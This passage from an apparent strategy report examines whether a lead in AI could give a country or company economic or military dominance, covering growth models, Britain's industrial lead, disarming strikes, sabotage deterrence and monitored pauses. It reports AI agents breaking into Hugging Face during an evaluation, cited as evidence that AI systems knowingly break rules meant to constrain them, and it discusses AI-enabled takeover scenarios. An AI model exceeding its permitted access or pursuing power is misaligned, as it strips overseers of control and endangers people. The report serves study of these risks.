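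Davidson (2021) finds historical support for the second premise in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to reach 3 per cent. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. Output per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1900.

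AI workers could restore the loop, because a country could make more of them as it got richer. Davidson considers growth above 30 per cent a year plausible this century but far from certain. But the experts in a survey he cites all thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in output per head would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. The survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI, however.

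For the third premise, suppose one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow at 3 per cent a year. The larger one is then about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, that lead is worth seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times as large as the other. If growth only speeds up to a doubling every ten years, it is 2.6 times as large. One country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if growth becomes extremely fast.

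### Trade and the half-way mark

The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other countries trade with one another, they form an economy three times as large. When growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, that combined economy outgrows America's. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest of the world.

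The United States and its allies only just qualify. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, and without Australia, the smallest of them, the total would fall below half.

The half-way mark applies only if both sides are equally good at turning output into growth, which may not be true when one has better AI. A country with a quarter of world output is one-third the size of its rivals combined. It keeps pace with them if its constant k in the growth equation is 3^(p−1) times theirs, which is three times at p = 2 but only about 1.25 times at p = 1.2. When feedback is this weak, a lasting technological advantage of about 25 per cent would be enough to keep pace.

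### The cost of going alone

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. In that case, if America had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards.

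The loss would also matter less in a fast-growing economy. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 37 years to recover from a threefold fall in output, while one that doubles every year takes 19 months. A leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms of trade. Davidson therefore does not find this objection convincing.

But his example depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output, and a break cuts its output to a third but everyone else's only to a half. The two sides would then have equal output, and the leader would have lost the majority it was relying on. A supplier such as ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait for the follower's AI, particularly if the follower was only six months behind.

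### Why selling AI spreads growth

Davidson takes copying more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and a follower's own AI might help it do the same. The leading country can keep some research methods secret, but it cannot stop buyers from taking apart the robots it exports.

Growth may spread to other countries even without copying. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the leading country, so many of the new machines would be too, as in the earlier example of German factories that build robots with American AI. Those machines could then build more machines, and the host governments could tax the output.

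Selling AI abroad can make a country richer while reducing its share of the world economy. If America produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, and a sale adds 1 unit to American output and 2 to output abroad, its share falls from 60 to about 59 per cent. Forbidding the sale would cost America revenue, and the customer might buy from a Chinese competitor instead.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. Davidson doubts that the United States would make that effort as things stand, partly because it would mean impoverishing friendly democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a small group would seize power and pursue dominance.

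A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a worrying precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a government could stop parts of its own country from breaking away.

Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and other countries could then catch up. The leader might make its position permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed resources only in proportion to their output, those claims would preserve an existing lead but not create one.

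### Why economic gains may come slowly

Most economic forecasts assume that AI will do only some of the work that people do. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report that promotes American dominance in AI, collects several such forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, while the highest ten-year estimate, from a paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, is 45 per cent. Even if America gained 45 per cent and no other country gained anything, America's share of world output would rise only from 25 to about 33 per cent.

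The same report cites a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, in which AI does every human task and the economy grows by at least 45 per cent a year. The forecasts differ so much mainly because of different assumptions about how much human work remains.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it. He studies general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity. In his account, the United States overtook Britain because it spread new machine-making methods widely, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers. Germany, which excelled in the chemical industry, did not gain as much. If AI follows this pattern, a country with slightly worse models but more people who know how to use them could gain more than the leader.

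In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. Companies have to reorganise work around a new technology, and regulators restrict it where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors took about forty years to raise factory productivity substantially, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. The Council of Economic Advisers similarly attributes much of the productivity growth of the 1990s to investments from the 1970s and 1980s.

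Data from 2026 show AI use spreading faster than its benefits. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

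The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that investment in AI added 1.3 per cent to American output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. That figure counts spending on things such as data centres and excludes any productivity gains from using them.

All this is good evidence that today's AI will not quickly make one country economically dominant. It is weaker evidence about Davidson's scenario, which starts when AI and robots can do every job. A company could then hire an AI worker without redesigning the job around it, though it would still need permits, electricity and machines.

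### How Britain led and lost its lead

Davidson's historical comparison is Britain, whose share of world output he says rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. But his eightfold figure runs from 1500 to 1900, and much of the increase came before industrialisation. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, gives these shares of world output, of which those before 1820 rest on more conjecture:

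| Year | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 18.9% |

Britain's share of world output rose about threefold between 1700 and 1870. If American output grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain's did over that period, America would produce about 53 per cent of world output. If it grew only as much as Britain's did between 1820 and 1870, America's share would be below 40 per cent.

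Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per head grew by only 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870. Britain pulled ahead largely because its economy shrank less often than others did. By Maddison's figures, about half of the rise in Britain's share of world output after 1700 came from its population growing faster than the world's. In Davidson's scenario, growth in the number of AI workers and robots would have the same effect, and a country could make them much faster than it could raise children.

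British machines saved labour but burned coal, which suited Britain's high wages and cheap coal, so rivals did not adopt them at once. Later improvements made the machines profitable elsewhere. AI may also spread unevenly, because replacing a worker saves less money where wages are low.

Britain also tried to stop its technology from spreading. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater nevertheless left for America in 1789, having memorized the design of British cotton-spinning machines, and built a mill in Rhode Island.

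The United States had almost matched Britain's total output by 1870, and it led in output per head by the early twentieth century. Broadberry attributes the catch-up partly to the ease of borrowing technology. About half of workers in the United States and Germany were in agriculture around 1870, compared with 22 per cent in Britain, so both countries also had more farm workers to move into better-paid work. Barriers to competition later slowed Britain's response to new technology.

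Britain's share of the world economy was much smaller than its share of industry, even when it was the industrial leader. The lecture notes *World Capitalism* put its share of world industrial production at 32 per cent in 1870, when it had 9 per cent of total output. By the First World War its industrial share had fallen to 14 per cent. Britain's example shows that an early lead can last for decades, but Britain never produced most of the world's output, and growth never became fast enough to test Davidson's third premise.

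### Three clocks

Whether an AI lead becomes economic dominance depends on how long the rival takes to get equally good AI, how long the leader takes to spread AI through its economy, and how long it takes to build the factories and power plants that AI needs.

Suppose the rival is 6.5 months behind and adoption takes ten years at a steady pace. When the rival gets equivalent AI, the leader has completed only about 5 per cent of its adoption. If full adoption eventually raises output by 45 per cent, the leader's output has risen by about 2.4 per cent. A rival that completes adoption in eight years instead of ten overtakes the leader's level of adoption in less than three years.

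Full automation would speed up adoption, but machines would still take time to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the limit on growth is then how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The industrial explosion* predicts that this growth will start after the intelligence explosion and be slower, because robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI.

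The next table assumes that America starts with 25 per cent of world output and a fully automated economy, while the rest of the world does not grow. Both assumptions favour America.

| American output doubles every | American share after 6.5 months | Time to reach half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 33% | 19 months |
| 3 months | 60% | 4.8 months |
| 1 month | 97% | 1.6 months |

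With a 6.5-month lead, America passes half of world output only if its economy doubles about every four months or faster. At Binder's pace, the rival gets AI as good as America's more than a year before America passes half. Time spent adopting AI or building the first automated factories makes it even harder for America to get there before the rival catches up.

A single company would need even faster growth. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If its capital doubled only once a year, it would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson later decided that a company overtaking everyone else was more plausible than he had thought, because it might begin building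 after a software intelligence explosion had already given it much better AI.

The leader has more time if it can delay the rival, for instance by restricting the rival's access to chips, and needs less time if it starts with a larger share of the world economy. A bloc with 45 per cent of world output would reach half in about three and a half months if its output doubled every year, well within a 6.5-month lead. To keep increasing its share after that, it would still have to stop its own companies from selling the technology to everyone else.

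## From an AI lead to military dominance

A country that never produces most of the world's output could still dominate everyone else if AI gave it weapons that nobody could resist. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow this, is an ability, so a state could have it and never use it. For an AI lead to end in actual domination, four things have to be true:

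1. The leader stays ahead for long enough to use its lead.
2. It turns its AI capability into usable force in that time.
3. That force overcomes the rival's defences and its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
4. The leader recognises its advantage and acts on it.

If each of these has a 60 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of domination is about 13 per cent.

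Published opinions vary widely on whether a lead in AI would bring military dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that a lead of only months could plausibly be enough. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, assumes that one country alone has superintelligence and still puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent.

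### How long the lead lasts

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could gain such an advantage without a sudden intelligence explosion. He borrowed a forecast from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. In such a future, Kokotajlo saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project could take over the world if it chose to. His argument has three steps:

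1. Several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance against the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 3 and 0.3 years is worth the same 30 years.
3. Technology projects often have leads that long. One could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries and living on investors' money, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research.

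He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make its own.

It is doubtful that a lead of months in AI would match a lead of decades in the past. Kokotajlo equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own figure for the speed-up gives 5 to 50 years. Six months is worth 30 years only if progress is 60 times as fast. A state 30 years ahead would also have 30 years' worth of better ships, aircraft and trained crews, whereas an AI project six months ahead may have little more than better ideas.

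In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later explains a different mistake, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and the whole field finds 10 a year, so the project is three years ahead. If the field speeds up tenfold and publishes most of what it finds, the same 30 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. By his second step, the lead that the project needs has also shrunk tenfold, from 30 years to three. The project therefore has a tenth of the lead it needs both before and after the acceleration, because it needs 300 secret ideas in either case.

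The leader could collect those ideas if it made enough discoveries itself and kept them secret. Kokotajlo still guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. But he accepted that his original argument was wrong, and that such an advantage becomes less likely the more widely research is spread.

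Christiano expected closer competition because a single project starts out small. In a comment under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which needs heavy spending on personnel and equipment, so a company that grew rich on AI was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anyone. A project that won't sell its innovations also gives up revenue that could have paid for compute, though a government could fund a secret project from taxes.

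Christiano made an exception for very fast change, especially if it surprised most of the world. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less about states than about companies. Christiano told Kokotajlo that a major power could well pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that took over the American government from within, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, rather than one that went to war with it.

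The record since 2023 fits Christiano's expectation so far, but people led most of the research in those years.

### From software to weapons

Suppose the leader has a six-month lead and immediately starts work on a new weapon. The table gives hypothetical times, in months, for four kinds of weapon. The last column assumes that AI makes design ten times as fast and everything else twice as fast.

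| Weapon | Design | Testing | Building and deployment | Total | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Drone fleet | 6 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 13 |
| Submarine detection | 24 | 24 | 60 | 108 | 44 |
| Missile defence | 36 | 36 | 84 | 156 | 64 |

Making design instantaneous would hardly help, because missile defence would still take 60 months. Real programmes can be slow even when governments give them high priority. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, and the first test came in July 1945. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

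The leader does not have to finish within six months. If the rival builds the same weapon at the same speed, it finishes six months after the leader no matter how long the work takes, and the leader has the weapon to itself until then.

Long programmes are risky for the leader because the rival can respond with something cheaper than a copy of the leader's system. In the table, the rival reaches the leader's starting level of AI in month 6, but the leader's missile shield is not ready until month 64. That gives the rival almost five years to develop decoys or build extra missiles. A cyber attack is ready after about a month, nearly five months before the rival's AI reaches the leader's starting level. A short AI lead therefore matters most for software, which the leader can copy to thousands of machines without building a factory.

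In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects AI's benefits to arrive in an order that would hinder an attacker. Provably secure software would come early, because AI is already good at writing code and proving theorems. Huge manufacturing capacity would come later, and large-scale deployment of new systems later still. If he is right, a rival could start replacing its vulnerable software before the leader's factories could produce an overwhelming drone fleet. The rival would still have to install the new software on a lot of old equipment.

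### How far cyber attacks could go

AI's hacking ability rose quickly in 2026, both in AISI's simulated attacks and against real targets. METR's investigation found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July.

Disarming a state is much harder than succeeding in a simulated attack or breaking into a company's network. A military network may have active defenders, equipment the attacker doesn't know, and parts with no outside connection. An attacker that gets in must then disable many systems at the same time and keep them disabled until its other forces have exploited the gap. If the rival restores its communications after two days, it may still have most of its missiles.

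States have also had deep access to each other's systems without dominating each other. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before investigators discovered it in 2023. China might be able to do serious damage with such access in a war, but it could not stop American submarines from firing back.

Superintelligence might change this. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* acknowledges that it could produce a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. No current test comes close to measuring such a capability. Current tests do make it plausible that an AI leader could do a lot of economic damage, or gain a significant advantage at the start of a conventional war.

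### Whether AI could prevent retaliation

Second-strike forces can deter a country with a much larger arsenal as long as a few weapons survive and reach their targets. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the country leading in AI would have to find nearly all of the rival's weapons, stop them in flight or prevent anyone from giving the order to fire.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could help with each part of a disarming attack. Better analysis of intelligence could reveal where warheads, missiles and submarines are. Fast autonomous weapons could then attack them, or knock out the command centres, before the rival could react. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* adds that navies cannot redesign their submarines quickly. If science went ten times as fast, the eleven years needed to build a Columbia-class submarine would bring 110 years of progress at today's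 pace. The US Navy plans to use the class until late in the century.

On the other side, Fearon argues in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report that he applies this argument to missile shields and to the search for submarines and mobile launchers.

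Having more weapons makes a defender harder to disarm if each weapon's chance of escaping is independent of the others'. Suppose the rival has six submarines at sea and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all six is only about 74 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the leader needs a 99.8 per cent chance against each submarine. If the rival also has 100 mobile launchers, the leader needs a 99.99 per cent chance against each target.

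*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be for a first strike to pay:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D)/π

V is the value of victory at which attacking and waiting are equally good, I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 74 per cent chance of disarming the rival is better than waiting only if victory is worth more than about 370. If the chance rises to 99 per cent, that threshold falls to about 20.

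The paper then says that a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no equivalent of this threshold, because in its model the winner dominates every domain. That assumes the point in dispute. If the loser still has submarines that the winner cannot find, the winner faces the same nuclear threshold as before.

The calculation changes if all the submarines rely on the same thing to stay hidden. A new sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the sea would expose them all at once, and the leader's chance of success would then be roughly the chance that the sensor worked as well in war as in trials. This seems the most plausible way for AI to undermine retaliation, since it would take only one scientific discovery. The leader could test the sensor on its own submarines, but it could not be sure that the rival's were equally visible or that the rival had no countermeasure ready.

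A missile shield has to be almost perfect to work alone. If China fired all of its roughly 620 usable warheads, a shield that stopped each one with 99.9 per cent probability would still have a 46 per cent chance of letting at least one through. A shield would work much better after a first strike had destroyed most of the missiles, so the two capabilities are more dangerous together.

Nobody can settle whether a true superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about it might be like gorillas pondering how humans would defeat them. This uncertainty should make people less confident in both Fearon's conclusion and Aschenbrenner's.

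### Winning a war and controlling a country

Complete domination requires more than disarming the rival. Mateusz, writing in early 2025 about work at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that America failed to achieve its political aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. These wars are a limited guide, because America was not willing to do whatever it took to win them. The side leading in AI might also have robots to do the work of occupying soldiers.

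Writers who expect a decisive advantage often cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Participants in KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about what it shows. Disease killed many of the defenders, and large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI seeking power could find local allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war.

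Mateusz also describes advantages that fall short of dominance. The leader might be sure of winning a war but only with heavy losses, or might have more bargaining power without being able to dictate terms. Such an advantage seems much easier to get from a six-month lead than dominance, and could still decide a dispute over Taiwan.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so on 29 August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had the most powerful weapon ever made, a lead about eight times as long as the one in the table above. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own bomb.

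One explanation is that America had the advantage and chose not to use it. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano thought a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was probably decisive but a two-year lead would not have been. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted America to attack before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. A commenter suggests that killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable when America could not call it self-defence.

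Other commenters doubt that the advantage was decisive. One puts the American stock at fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and another at barely a dozen, most of them unusable. These figures are too inconsistent to rely on, but even the higher one is small for a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union. Slow bombers would have had to carry the bombs past new jet fighters. The Soviets had survived the loss of much of their army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe.

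America also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. Some planners reportedly expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb, and a leader that expects its monopoly to last until 1955 or 1965 has little reason to hurry. America tried to lock in its advantage during this period by enlarging its stockpile, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but much of the gap closed from the early 1960s onward.

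The comparison with AI fails in several ways, which do not all support the same conclusion. Fissile material was the bottleneck for the bomb. Ord (2022) grades the steps towards building it by difficulty, with the hardest grade for those that took many years of worldwide science or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. A developer can copy a trained AI model immediately, limited mainly by chips. AI might also speed up research on better AI, whereas the early bombs did nothing to speed up research on better bombs.

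An AI leader might also be more willing to act, because it could have less bloody options than destroying cities. But it would face a nuclear-armed rival. America had no such rival in 1945, so its nuclear monopoly was in that respect easier to exploit than an AI lead would be today, and America still did not exploit it.

### Whether the leader would know

An AI leader may find it harder to recognise its advantage than America did, because AI is harder to count than bombs. Drexler argues that no side can be confident of winning an AI race, partly because new weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. Tanks, radar and small drones all surprised the armies that first used or faced them. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House volume, sees the long period of ambiguity before AGI as a major danger because it increases the risk of miscalculation. A leader could, for example,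 wrongly believe that its advantage was decisive.

Even a leader with accurate information might hold back. One participant in the reading group argued that America would probably have refused a 50-50 gamble between global supremacy and destruction, but thought that an AI acting on its own goals might accept it.

The leader's AI could also refuse to cooperate. Delaney thinks a superintelligence unwilling to help its country disempower others would strongly protect against domination. A government that wanted world domination would presumably try to train a more obedient system, but might not succeed. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as part of the evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. This behavior is a reason not to trust an AI with a disarming strike.

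### What rapid compounding would change

If AI progress compounded, a lead of the same number of months would put the leader further ahead. But even if a software explosion packed ten years of AI progress into one, a six-month lead would equal only five years of progress. That is far less than Kokotajlo's 30 years, and it would be in software alone.

A cyber attack could be ready in time without any compounding. With the invented times in the table, a leader would have to speed up every stage fivefold to finish a drone fleet within six months, and 26-fold to finish a missile shield in that time. Compounding in AI research would not be enough unless it also sped up work in factories and at test ranges.

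The rival's ability to retaliate could survive even very rapid compounding, because its submarines already exist and only a few have to escape. The leader would need to discover a way to locate nearly all of them before the rival could respond, and this may be physically impossible. Compounding also has little influence on whether a government wants to dominate the world. It could make an attack more likely to succeed, and so more tempting, but a leader that valued its cities more than supremacy would still need to be almost certain that no missile would get through.

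## Coalitions, sabotage and agreements

A follower that would otherwise keep falling behind can pool its resources with other followers, threaten to sabotage the leader's work, or negotiate limits with the leader.

### Pooling compute and research

In the growth equation, the constant k equals θ × C^λ, so followers can raise it by combining their compute. Suppose they also share their best methods, so the coalition is as capable as its best member. It then grows faster than the leader in percentage terms if

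f × N/C > R^((p − 1)/λ)

N is the members' combined compute, f is the share of it that does useful joint work, C is the leader's compute, and R is the leader's capability divided by the coalition's. With p at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, the exponent is 0.4. The coalition's useful compute must then exceed 1.3 times the leader's if the leader is twice as capable, and 2.5 times if the leader is ten times as capable. Once the coalition meets this requirement, R shrinks and the requirement falls, so the coalition eventually overtakes the leader if its advantage in compute lasts. Copying from the leader also lowers the requirement.

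Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Meta together had 1.26 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If they wasted none of it, that would be enough against a leader up to 1.8 times as capable. If they wasted a fifth, they would have almost no compute advantage over OpenAI.

Countries would find it much harder. America has about 72 per cent of AI compute, so all other countries together have only about 39 per cent as much. Gan calculates that a follower needs half the leader's compute to stay six months behind without copying, assuming that compute doubles every six months. Such a follower would always have the compute the leader had six months earlier, so it could retrace the leader's path. By the same reasoning, a coalition of every country except America would settle about eight months behind.

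A coalition can also fall apart if its members hide their best methods from one another, or if the leader wins a member over by offering chips or access to its models. A defection both weakens the coalition and strengthens the leader. If the coalition has 60 units of compute and the leader has 50, a member that defects with 10 units leaves the coalition with 50 and the leader with 60. Members also have a reason to hold back if they expect to race one another after overtaking the leader.

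### The threat of sabotage

A follower too weak to catch up may still be able to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they propose that states make this escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections.

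Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) against its critics. The plan uses the threat of sabotage mainly to deter fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They argue that the threat is realistic because large data centres are hard to put underground, most developers have lax security and the chip supply chain is fragile. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts before the project succeeds.

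In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress. As an invented example, suppose an intelligence agency has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a fully automated project in any month when one is running, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any other month. If such a project runs in one month out of a hundred, about 85 per cent of alarms are false. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say any race to superintelligence has this problem and that inspections would reduce it. Their reply is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that the deterrent would work before inspections exist.

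MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Even Anthropic relied on its own models' ratings to measure how much of its research Claude leads, and a foreign agency would find it even harder to tell when that research had become fully autonomous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat.

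There may also be too little time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. But even a long recursion can leave little warning. In Gan's 18-month scenario, capability reaches the halfway point after about 15 months, so a state that only then became sure of the danger would have about three months left.

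MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop a rival's progress. With λ at 0.5, destroying half of the leader's compute slows its research by only 29 per cent, and the leader keeps its weights and methods. If parity is unstable, the gap starts to grow again after an attack, as it does after a theft, so the saboteur has to keep attacking.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because giving up a programme would be about as bad for a state as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that races anyway must spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which slows its research and reveals its intentions. Rehman and colleagues also fear attacks based on bad intelligence, and call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. That argument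 concerns who would be to blame, and gives little reason to expect a nuclear-armed state to accept the bombing of its data centres.

### How long a pause can last

Gan models an agreement in which a leader and a follower both stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research. Either could secretly restart. The payoffs are the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
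|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race. Monitoring can change this:

1. Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. This costs each country 27 × m.
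2. After a discovery, the other country restarts, because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.
3. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of discovery in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent.
4. If the other country has w months to respond, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so m × w must be at least 0.383.
5. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. That limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
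6. Both requirements can hold only if w is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5, or about 6.89 months.

The time to respond shrinks during the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding compute, so the later a follower restarts, the faster it does its research and the less time it needs to reach the level at which the leader paused.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
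|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The rivals can sustain cooperation through month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain cooperation through month 31.8, when the scheduled restart is too close for a cheater to catch up first. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If the leader needs a month to restart its research, the last month in which cooperation is sustainable falls from 18.9 to 14.8. Committing both sides to the same verified safety research extends that limit to month 25.5, because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable.

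The closer two rivals are, the less warning there is before a cheat catches up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A coalition with half the leader's compute and no copying would take 6 months. Both times are too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost, so followers that pool compute to restore a balance may make a pause harder to agree. If the two sides are also equal in capability, a secret restart puts the cheat ahead immediately, and an agreement is possible only if a short lead is not decisive. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it can't be sustained at all if six months is enough.

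Gan chose the payoffs, monitoring costs and compute growth to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last date falls to month 10.9. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start does overtake the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, so the dates matter only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Even when monitoring is sufficient, both countries may still race, because neither wants to pause if it expects the other to cheat.

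### Whether a shared danger restrains a race

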